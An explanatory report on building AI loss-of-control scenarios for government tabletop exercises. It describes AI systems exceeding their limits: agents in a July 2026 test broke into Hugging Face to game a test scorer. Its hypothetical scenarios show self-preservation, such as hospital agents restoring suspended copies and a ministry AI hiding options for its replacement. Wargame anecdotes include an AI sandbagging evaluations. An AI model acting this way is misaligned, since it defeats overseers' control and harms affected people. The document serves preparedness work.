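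In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might be little better off than one with none. Only the existential scenarios required a set of four containment powers, over computing hardware, models, deployment and infrastructure.

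Mengesha and colleagues argue that if most rules give the same ranking, a government can start work before deciding how much risk it will accept. That would be useful, but some of the agreement comes from how the rules are defined. All five require an effectiveness score of at least 2, so a capability that does well under one is more likely to do well under the others. The ratings are also sparse, with none of the 13 capabilities rated more than twice. To fill the whole matrix, raters would have to judge 1,820 capability-scenario pairs on five criteria each. The team tried using language models as raters but wants to check them against experts before relying on them.

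Even without probabilities, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. Adding eight cyber scenarios to the library, for example, would move every capability that helps against cyberattacks up the ranking. Most of the current scenarios also fit a world of fast AI progress. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so each country still has to find out what its own government can do.

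The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) using nine yes-or-no parameters as axes, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether one developer leads by a year. These give 512 combinations, too many to write up, so CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. One rule, that the United States and China would not enter an AI arms race unless AI could speed up AI research, removes 128 combinations by itself. CFG chose not to assign likelihoods to the finished scenarios, although it had roughly judged likelihood when deciding which ones to develop.

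### Hazard analysis

Axes tell a writer what kind of emergency to describe, but not how it happens. A designer can work that out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Its users assume that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars were taken on a ferry, the ferry's movement disabled them, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

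*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sets out four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what, with orders going down and information coming back up. For each order, they then consider four ways it could go wrong: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it isn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

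Carlucci and colleagues did this for an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One of the orders in their diagram is the safety team's command to shut down a copy of the agent. The command could come after the agent has done the damage, perhaps because the warning sat in a queue, or because the team saw the danger at once but had to wait for approval. An exercise designer could use either version with little change. Barrett and colleagues add a case in which the operators know they should switch the system off but won't, because they have come to depend on it.

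STPA suits crisis simulations because each order in the diagram comes from someone who can be a player. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) suggests that AI companies share scenarios derived with STPA with governments for use in tabletop exercises. He thinks the analysis would help most if the diagram also covered regulators and the companies that supply computing power.

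The method's main weakness is that analysts won't find a failure involving someone they left out of the diagram. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives scenarios a formal structure so that reviewers can spot gaps, but this works best for gaps inside the diagram. Barrett and colleagues left out collusion between AI agents in different organisations, and they say no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same sources. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, but they are promoting their own method. STPA also doesn't rank scenarios by importance, so a designer may have fifty ways for a shutdown to fail and no basis for choosing among them.

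### Working backwards from an outcome

Backcasting means starting from an outcome and repeatedly asking what must have happened just before, until the chain reaches the present. Suppose the outcome is that copies of a model are running where nobody can find them. The model's files must have left the developer, somebody or something must have paid for servers, and whoever watches for unusual activity must have missed it or kept quiet. Each of these events has several possible causes. For example, the model might have sent the files out itself, an employee might have stolen them, or a partner company might have stored them carelessly.

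Engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. It shows where a single safeguard would have been enough, because blocking any necessary condition prevents the outcome. The writer also has to explain why the existing defences failed, which can be forgotten when starting from the present. A good time to try this is straight after playing the crisis, as some of RAND's Day After groups do, because the players then have a reason to care about the answer.

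Backcasting starts from a chosen outcome, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. The finished chain can also make the disaster look more likely than it is, because the writer chose every link to lead there. Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside because the method traces a disaster to parts that failed, and so misses cases like the ferry. Fault trees also need an identifiable trigger, which may not exist when a company loses control of its software over two years.

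Backcasting is still the best choice for outcomes too extreme to play out in a simulation. Gruetzemacher argues that where regaining control of an AI system would be impossible, governments need to invest beforehand in limiting what it could attack. Players can work back from such an outcome to the last month in which somebody could have prevented it.

### Assembling an incident from known parts

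A designer can also invent an incident by combining events from separate real ones. The number of such events is growing. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI declared an incident and ended the tests.

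A designer can take from this case an agent that exceeds its task, a clue that comes from network traffic instead of the agent's reasoning, and a sensible set of first steps. Fraudsters already rent servers with stolen cards, and computer worms already copy themselves. Together, these parts make up most of the agency's escaped-model scenario. A sceptical player will find it hard to dismiss any of them, and an expert on payment fraud can correct the stolen-card detail without knowing anything about AI.

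The way the parts fit together has no precedent. The ferry operators knew about moving ships and the rental company knew about car thieves, but neither expected the result. The figure of 10 in 122 doesn't help much, since it comes from particular models under unusually permissive conditions. The method also excludes anything that AI has not yet done, which is a serious omission when the technology changes every few months.

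### A worked example

The agency can use all of these methods on one problem. It begins by writing a sentence for each of the eight combinations of the three loss-of-control axes. The examples below are illustrations, not entries from Mengesha and colleagues' library.

| Access to the AI | Harm | Self-improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Tangible | No | A developer's unreleased model escapes to rented servers and steals money to pay for them. |
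| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A model designed entirely by other AI systems takes over its data centre and locks out the staff. |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No | The AI that drafts a ministry's briefings leaves out anything that might lead to its replacement. |
| Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A developer's models train their successors to hide faults from safety tests. |
| Diffuse | Tangible | No | Copies of a purchasing agent in hundreds of hospitals cancel drug orders and restart one another when staff stop them. |
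| Diffuse | Tangible | Yes | Freely available agents rewrite their own code, spread between companies and overload the power grid. |
| Diffuse | Intangible | No | AI companions used by millions of people begin to turn them against official warnings. |
| Diffuse | Intangible | Yes | Agents that keep improving one another alter public records until nobody knows which are genuine. |

All of the agency's work so far concerns the first row. Its procedure for closing cloud accounts would do nothing about the ministry's briefings and might do harm in the hospitals. The hospital case is therefore a good one to develop. It also has a clear beginning and doesn't require players to imagine new technology. The scenario might read as follows.

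*On a Monday in March, a software company updates the AI agent that 300 hospitals use to order drugs. The new version is better at finding waste, and it cancels orders for drugs that it considers overstocked. The company has instructed every copy to keep the service running. On Wednesday, two hospitals run short of a blood thinner and suspend their copies, but copies at neighbouring hospitals treat this as a fault and restore them from backup. By Friday, eleven hospitals are short of drugs and one patient has died. The company tries to withdraw the update, and the agents reverse that too. Few of the hospital staff have placed an order by hand in two years.*

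Each method contributed to the scenario. The axes led the agency away from its usual subject. The update comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who warn that a new model can behave differently overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one. As on the ferry, every copy follows its makers' instructions. Working back from the patient's death shows that it could happen only if the hospitals had also lost their manual ordering, a condition the writer could easily have left out.

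The agency can now put four questions to the scenario, the same ones that Mengesha and colleagues use for their escaped model.

**Who detects it?** A hospital pharmacist notices an empty shelf on Wednesday, but she can't tell from it that an AI agent cancelled the orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, but an agent that cancels orders openly shows none of those three. To find the cause, someone has to compare the complaints from two hospitals and notice that both use the same software, and that may not be anyone's job.

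The health ministry deals with drug shortages and the cyber agency with dangerous software, so each can reasonably expect the other to lead. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. That might go wrong here, because "loss of control" suggests an AI body should lead, while the most urgent task is moving drugs between hospitals. It may be just as unclear who has authority within the software company. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published safety frameworks give somebody authority to expand a model's use but give nobody authority to reduce it.

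**Who must be consulted?** The hospitals know which wards can manage without the agent, and the wholesalers know what is in stock. The company that trained the underlying model may understand the agent's behaviour better than the company that sells it. If foreign hospitals use the same agent, their governments need to know before anyone shuts it down. An official would struggle to reach all these people on a Friday evening.

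**Which legal powers apply?** The European Union has required reports of serious AI incidents since August 2026, and California since January of that year. Mengesha and colleagues note that such laws are written as if the authority receiving the report can contain and repair the damage. In the hospital case, somebody would need the power to make the company withdraw its product or to make hospitals disconnect software they have paid for. As with the cloud accounts, a lawyer should establish before the exercise whether anyone has that power.

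The agency can also rate a capability against the scenario, for example cutting off the deployed agent everywhere at once. The rating applies to Friday, because on Wednesday the government doesn't know that the need exists. The cut-off scores 3 for effectiveness because it would end the cancellations. It is also necessary, because the agents undo every smaller step. But it would disrupt 289 hospitals that have no shortage and whose patients were hardly at risk, so it also scores 3 for externalities. The cut-off therefore meets the load-bearing rule but fails the no-regret rule, and two reasonable governments could disagree about whether to prepare it. Both would want a register of the hospitals that use the agent, since a register is cheap and neither government could improvise the cut-off without that information.

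### One long story or many short ones

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* chronologically rather than building it from axes. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They had no particular ending in mind. The story ended in a race that went badly, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it.

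AI 2027 was meant to be as accurate a prediction as possible, and it extends trends in computing power and test results through 2026. It describes its forecasts after that as much less certain, and says progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. It uses 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though the team's median estimates were somewhat later. It presents the scenario as one of many possible futures.

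A detailed story shows how one event leads to another. In the January 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, a company's safety team finds that its newest model could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it ever escaped. The first row of the agency's table describes the same situation, but by this point in the story the reader also knows why the company built such a model, how weak its security is, and why China's leaders are thinking of stealing it. A single sentence in a table can't supply this context, and a short scenario can hide a contradiction that its writer would have discovered by working out the events day by day.

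Each extra detail also makes the story less likely to come true. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from those before it, the whole sequence has a 12% chance. A detailed story can still help people think, and *AI 2027* says that painting the whole picture brought up questions and connections that had been missed. But a government that prepared only for that story would be betting on a single scenario, just like one that prepared only for the top entry in its risk register.

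The 25 exercises are perhaps the most useful part of the method to copy. Players can supply reactions that the writer would never have thought of, as Schelling argued, so a designer can use early runs to write the scenario as well as to test it. But if players in the AI Futures Project's wargame end up in a similar race, this doesn't independently confirm the story, because earlier players helped to write it.

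Several of CFG's ten or so stories share an opening and then divide at a particular event, so readers can see how that event changes the outcome. Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts, and their comments substantially changed at least one story. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. The experts described a long stand-off instead, so the team wrote both endings. The whole process took eight months, which is too long for most exercises.

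Short scenarios are the better way for an agency with less time to decide what to prepare for. It can write eight in a day or two, and a paragraph is enough to show that nobody is responsible for a problem. Only the scenario it will play needs a long story, because a paragraph has too little detail for an events list. After the exercise, before the agency pays for a corrective action, it can check how many of the other seven scenarios the change would also help in.

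## Finding the scenario writer's bias

Most people would find the hospital scenario easier to believe than the single line in the agency's table that it was based on, even though every added detail makes it less likely to happen. Before running it, the agency should find out which details rest on evidence and which come from the writer's habits or interests.

### Why detail is convincing

Two events together can't be more probable than either alone, because every case of both is also a case of each. People often judge otherwise, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the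 feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

Their experiments on forecasts are closer to scenario writing. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and on average gave it 2.2%. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause an equally deadly flood, and gave it 3.1%. Professionals also made the mistake of rating the more specific event as more likely. That July, the experimenters tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of that break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

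A motive also makes a story more convincing. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the description of the killing added "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% thought so. An AI scenario will probably also seem more credible if the writer explains the AI's motive, although choosing one explanation rules out the others.

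The effect may be weaker than these numbers suggest. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the Linda test with small rewards for correct answers and found significantly fewer errors. Errors fell much further when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. But in the Linda problem, anyone who sees the answer can explain it to the others by comparing the two statements. Nobody in the flood or Istanbul experiments saw both versions, and players in a crisis simulation see only the detailed story.

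Suppose the agency's escaped-model scenario needs six things to happen within a year, and its writer gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones have already happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a model that can copy itself to outside servers. | 70% |
| The model tries to do so. | 49% |
| The developer's monitoring misses the attempt. | 34% |
| The model gets enough money to rent servers. | 24% |
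| Nobody notices for nine days. | 17% |
| A copy survives after the cloud companies close the accounts. | 12% |

Every step is more likely than not, so the story feels likely, but it has only about a 12% chance. The outcome has a higher chance, because backcasting showed other ways it could come about. If five other routes each had a 5% chance, and no two of the six routes could happen together, the outcome would have a 37% chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability from scenarios favour a chain of likely steps over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A writer with one good story can therefore overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of the outcome.

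### Where the bias comes from

Fiction is an obvious influence on AI scenarios. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, begins by comparing the attack to science fiction. Films need a villain and a climax, and a scenario writer who has seen many films may add both without noticing. The hospital agents example has no villain, which is one reason it would be an unlikely subject for a film.

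Recent events can lead scenario writers to neglect other risks. The US government wrote its 15 National Planning Scenarios a few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 12 of them concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this emphasis skewed FEMA's list of capabilities. Under a rule that scores each capability by the share of scenarios in which it is useful, one useful only against terrorists would score 80%, and one useful only in the other three emergencies would score 20%. Each of the 12 may have been reasonable, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have missed the problem. Sampling by axes is meant to prevent this imbalance.

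Sponsors mostly influence the choice of subject. RAND paid for its Robot Insurgency exercises partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for their concern about catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large. That is a fair reason to study a risk, but a reader who sees only the resulting scenarios could easily mistake them for evidence that the risk is likely.

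The writer's favoured policy is harder to spot, because a single sentence can build it into the scenario. In the hospital scenario, the agents reverse every smaller remedy, so the only thing that works is cutting them all off at once. Players would conclude that the government should have the power to do this, even if the agency's writer only wanted to make Friday more dramatic.

### Dark Winter's transmission rate

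The best-documented dispute over an exercise's assumptions concerns Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base to play the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, the disease spread from Oklahoma City to 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 days. *Uncertain Threat*, in Scientific American, reports that the designers assumed each infected person would infect 10 others, and that the scenario ended with as many as three million infections and one million deaths.

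That rate strongly affects the size of an outbreak. If an attack infects 100 people and each case infects three more, the third generation of spread adds 2,700 cases, compared with 100,000 if each infects 10. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study led from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used the lower rate.

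J. Michael Lane, a former director of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. He said they become infectious only once they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. Data from 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War support him on the usual rate. The median was two infections per case in the first generation, but the range was zero to 38.

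The designers had a serious defence. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, a web page about the exercise, cites European outbreaks in which patients had the potential to infect 10 to 20 others, and adds that smallpox had never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as the modern American one. Routine US vaccination ended in 1972, and the designers estimated that 80% of Americans were susceptible. Lane's figures came partly from populations with more immunity, so the true rate in 2001 could well have been higher than two or three.

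But the players didn't hear that the rate was in dispute. In the exercise script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), one of the principal designers plays a deputy health secretary and tells them that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. Another briefing mentioned a German hospital where one patient infected 30 people with smallpox. Scientific American counts 19 in what appears to be the same outbreak, in Meschede in 1970. The players also saw photographs of smallpox patients and watched television news clips.

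*Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) traces the epidemiology of the Dark Winter exercise largely to one outbreak, in Yugoslavia, and criticizes the designers for ignoring the social conditions in which it developed. An extreme case is reasonable for finding where a health system breaks. But the designers were wrong to present theirs as the historical norm, because players then couldn't tell whether they were preparing for a typical outbreak or the worst one.

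### Comparing a scenario with the July 2026 incident

AI scenario writers had nothing comparable to the record of outbreaks to argue over, but since July 2026 they have had at least one well-documented case. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) also gives the dates of the attack itself.

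| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handle a related security incident in July do not realise how significant this is. |
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion itself, announces it publicly. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
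| 19 July | A monitoring alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were involved. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. Booth reports that the disclosure laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In August, CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had since asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

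RAND published its report on Robot Insurgency in October 2025, nine months before the attack. A designer can compare RAND's scenario with the attack to see which of its assumptions to question, though the scenario was not a forecast.

| | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | A sudden attack that everyone notices | Warning signs from May, then a five-day intrusion that the victim announced three days after it ended |
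| Motive | Unknown, and the agents do not communicate | Mainly to fool the automated scorer of a test |
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles, with disruption worldwide | No reported deaths, and limited access to private data and credentials |
| Attribution | Nobody knows who is responsible, and a week later the government blames uncontrolled AI agents | The victim knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose, and their developer identified them 11 days after the attack began |

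The agents' motive would have been the hardest part for a scenario writer to invent. Early reports said that the agents were looking for test answers. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers. They were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI later found that its scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to defeat. In 2025, a reviewer might have objected to this plot as implausible.

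The attack was also messier than most fictional ones. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Fortune reports that most of them failed. Commercial AI models' usage rules blocked part of the defenders' investigation, and The Record reports that Hugging Face's staff switched to a model they could run themselves.

RAND's exercise did better at anticipating what responders would need. Its players asked for a reliable way to identify the origin or owner of AI agents, and for help in telling an accident from a deliberate attack. For several days, Hugging Face couldn't identify who was behind the agent that attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know who was running the system. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on the day OpenAI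 found the connection, didn't name the source either. RAND's players imagined the government building this ability, perhaps with AI companies' help, but in the real case the source was identified by OpenAI, the company that had caused the problem.

One incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it will happen or how bad the next case will be. Small accidents usually outnumber large ones, so a mild first case doesn't make a deadly attack implausible. A close match would have been weak evidence for a scenario, because a large enough library will contain something that resembles almost any event. The July models were also running with reduced safeguards and, in some cases, far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products allow. The public knows about the case only because the victim detected it and OpenAI chose to admit its part.

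More cases are appearing. By October, Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) also listed intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models. Planners may soon be able to estimate how often agents break into other companies' systems during tests, but that rate won't help them much in predicting attacks that kill people. These incidents could also introduce a new bias. If every scenario for the next few years begins in a developer's test environment, nobody will rehearse the hospital case, which begins with a routine software update.

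### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, argues in the Mapping Ignorance article that only humans go rogue. He objects that the word "rogue" makes the agents seem beyond their developers' control. He says nobody should be surprised that software tries everything if it hasn't been told what it may not do. Other sceptics told the Associated Press that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, added that stories about dangerous models help the company raise money, because investors take them as signs that the models are powerful.

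OpenAI's own results support part of Desai's argument. According to CyberScoop, the company found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's choices therefore mattered a great deal. But missing instructions don't explain everything. During the attack, one agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. No employee ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it only afterwards.

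The case fits only part of the usual definition of loss of control, because the company began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert. The agents acted against their operators' wishes, but the operators' main difficulty was that they didn't know this was happening. The case was probably a deviation on the three-degree scale in the first section.

A scenario writer has to choose the words even without settling the argument. Players who hear that a "rogue AI" is attacking will look for an enemy to defeat. If they hear that one company's test software has broken into another company, they will want to speak to the company that owns the software, and probably its lawyers. A neutral briefing could say that AI agents are inside a network and that nobody has admitted to running them. The facilitator can then note when the players start calling the agents rogue, and whether they stop asking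 who owns them.

### Ways to catch the bias

The agency can give the same one-line outcome to two people who don't confer and ask each to write a one-page story. Where the stories differ, at least one writer has made a choice that the outcome didn't require. The evidence for this method is indirect. The games played by RAND's two groups in the 1950s ended very differently, and neither group could have learned this from its own game. Two writers can also share a bias, particularly if they have read the same reports, so one should come from outside AI policy.

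It also helps if someone other than the writer checks what the players will hear. In Dark Winter, two of the principal designers gave the medical briefings themselves.

A red team of a few people gets the draft scenario and an hour to argue that it couldn't happen, or that it would end sooner than the writer says. Britain used a red team on its National Capabilities Assessment for the first time in 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but that shows only that governments are adopting the idea. Results from Charness and colleagues favour a team of at least three people who talk to one another, though their subjects were solving a problem with a provable answer, which a red team usually won't have.

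Subject experts alone are not enough to catch the writer's bias. When Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors cases from their own field, the doctors rated a pair of symptoms as more probable than the less likely symptom alone in 91% of their answers. An engineer who knows cloud servers well may still overestimate the probability of a scenario about them because it makes a good story.

**A list of assumptions with probabilities** for the hospital scenario might look like this, where each estimate is conditional on the rows above it being true.

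| Assumption | Writer's estimate | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent restore one another after staff suspend them. | 30% | Each hospital can protect itself. |
| The company cannot withdraw its update. | 40% | The company can end the crisis itself. |
| Staff can no longer order drugs by hand. | 50% | Shortages last hours instead of days. |
| Nobody links the shortages to the software before Friday. | 60% | The government can act before anyone dies. |

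The estimates multiply to about 4%. Moving all of them ten points up or down gives a product anywhere from 1% to 8%, which is too uncertain for ranking scenarios. The last column is more useful because it shows that the first two assumptions make a national cut-off seem necessary.

Some experiments support making people work with odds. In the Linda test, the share who made the error fell to 56% when Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would bet on. When students instead rated the two statements on a scale, 82% of those without statistical training made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Training made no difference when the statements were mixed into a longer list. The agency should therefore put the bare outcome next to the full story and ask reviewers to rate the likelihood of both. Better still, it can copy the Istanbul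 design and show each version to a different group. If the group with the full story gives the higher estimate, the details are making the outcome seem more likely.

**Rival scenarios.** The designer keeps the opening and changes the most doubtful assumption, or keeps the harm and changes its cause. Dark Winter's designers could have given one group of players a transmission rate of 3 and another a rate of 10, and compared their decisions. RAND's players did something similar within a single session. They disagreed about whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack, and looked for measures that would make sense in every case. They settled on strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. This method takes the most work of the four, because each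 scenario needs its own materials and run.

### How an improbable scenario can still find a real gap

A reasonable objection to all this checking is that the agency never meant to predict anything. A fire drill is useful even though the fire is imaginary, and people in an improbable scenario can still learn that nobody at their agency can order a shutdown.

Some of Dark Winter's findings did not depend on its transmission rate. The United States actually had about 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and deliveries of another 40 million would not begin until 2004. The exercise also revealed confusion between federal and state authorities, which would have caused trouble in a much smaller outbreak. Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox exercise, used a rate of no more than three, and its players still argued over which countries would share their vaccine. In Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds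 nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, an Atlantic Storm organiser said the designers had tried to choose figures that a broad range of health officials would accept, and that the problem was "big enough" without exaggeration.

But the importance of a gap can depend on the disputed number. The exercise could establish how many doses the country had, but not how many to buy, because that depended on the rate. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance, and after that only people who had been in contact with a patient. If he was right about the rate, 12 million doses might have been plenty, but if the designers were right, the country was dangerously short.

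The agency can apply the same test to its hospital scenario by removing the most doubtful assumption, that the agents restore one another. Each hospital can then suspend its own copy, and the case for a national cut-off largely disappears. But the government still has no list of the hospitals that use the agent, and somebody still has to telephone all 300 of them.

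## Representing the AI system in the exercise

In the hospital scenario, the drug-ordering agents restore any copy that staff suspend. That description is enough for someone reading the scenario, but in a live session a player may try something the writer never considered, such as feeding the agents false stock figures so that they order more. Somebody then has to decide what the agents do.

### Four ways to play the AI

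Designers can represent the AI system with a fixed script, an expert who plays it, a player who draws its goals at random, or a language model.

| Who or what decides the AI's moves | What players can discover | What the designers assume |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | Gaps in their own powers, plans and contacts | The AI would do the same whatever the players did |
| A human expert | How a thinking opponent gets round their measures | The expert is roughly right about the AI's goals and abilities |
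| A player who draws the AI's goals | Whether they can tell a trustworthy AI from a dangerous one | The list of possible goals and the odds of each |
| A language model | How much the outcome varies over many runs | The model acts in its role much as the AI in the story would |

A script suits an exercise that tests the responders, such as the cyber agency's night-time test or a Day After session. A designer can add conditions to the script, such as "if a hospital suspends its copy, a neighbour restores it within an hour", and half a page of these would cover the hospital agents. But no script can cover an AI that plans around the players. If officials try to trap an escaped model with a fake offer of server space, a script can't show them whether the trap would have worked.

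An expert playing the model can respond to the trap. She might send one copy to take the offer and watch what happens to it, and the officials would learn that they had revealed their plan. But the whole group is then responding to one person's theory of AI. She also decides for what may be thousands of copies, so they disagree only if she remembers to let them.

### Drawing the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's wargame, the AI player draws the AI's goals at random from a list that gives each goal a probability. Some goals match what people want, some conflict with it, and some are mixtures. Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Drawing goals at random fits the organisers' view that nobody can yet reliably set an AI's values.

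Keeping an AI's goals hidden shows players how badly they can misread it. In one game, according to someone who had heard about it, the leading Western AI was on humanity's side, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tried to measure its abilities, its player declared that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified the others. The player explained afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition. Players can also come up with AI behavior that few scriptwriters would have thought of. In another game, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with people's, yet they refused to build far more capable successors because they doubted that they could control them.

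The designers still have to guess the odds of drawing hostile goals, and their guess affects any overall result. Suppose the AI takes power in 70% of games when its goals are hostile and in 10% when they are friendly. If half the draws are hostile, it takes power in 40% of all games. That figure rises to 64% if 90% of draws are hostile and falls to 16% if 10% are, even though the players behave the same way. Designers should therefore report results separately for each kind of goal.

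### Two games with opposite results

Assumptions about governments can matter as much as the AI's goals. One participant compared two of the project's games. The humans won easily in a version similar to one called Plan A, where the US government is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It leads an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The AIs won easily in "Optimal China", where the Chinese government is the worried and competent one and the other players act roughly as people expect them to. China in that game will accept neither the risk of human extinction nor American dominance through AI.

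The participant's explanation is bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. China gains from almost any deal when the United States proposes a pause, because otherwise the Americans would probably win the race. But China has little to offer when it proposes a pause itself, since the United States is ahead and doesn't worry about losing control. In the game, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

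Two games can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it. Both governments changed between the versions, and the players and the AI's goals may have changed too. An organiser thought China could have played more boldly, and the story began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Even if the version made no difference, one win and one defeat would put the win in Plan A half the time by chance. If six games, three of each version, produced three wins and three defeats, all the wins would fall in Plan A by chance one time in 20. With eight games split evenly in the same way, the chance would be one in 70. Still, the two games are a good reason to try a second version before blaming a defeat on the AI.

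The participant was also not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games, which can gain control early by advising everyone important and exploiting their quarrels. If nobody has written down how persuasive the AI is, the most confident person at the table will probably decide.

### Writing a capability sheet

A capability sheet is a page that lists what the AI in the story can and can't do, how fast it can act, and at what cost, with the evidence for each line. Whoever plays the AI has to stay within those limits, and the control cell uses the sheet when ruling on moves. The other players see only what their characters would know.

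Each line in the description of the AI system should be specific enough to settle a dispute about what the AI can do, such as "needs at least five hours to take over a company network" rather than "very good at hacking." The designer should also mark each line as measured, calculated or assumed. The limits need the most care, because without them the AI's player can answer every move by inventing a new ability. They are also the hardest lines to support, because failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested.

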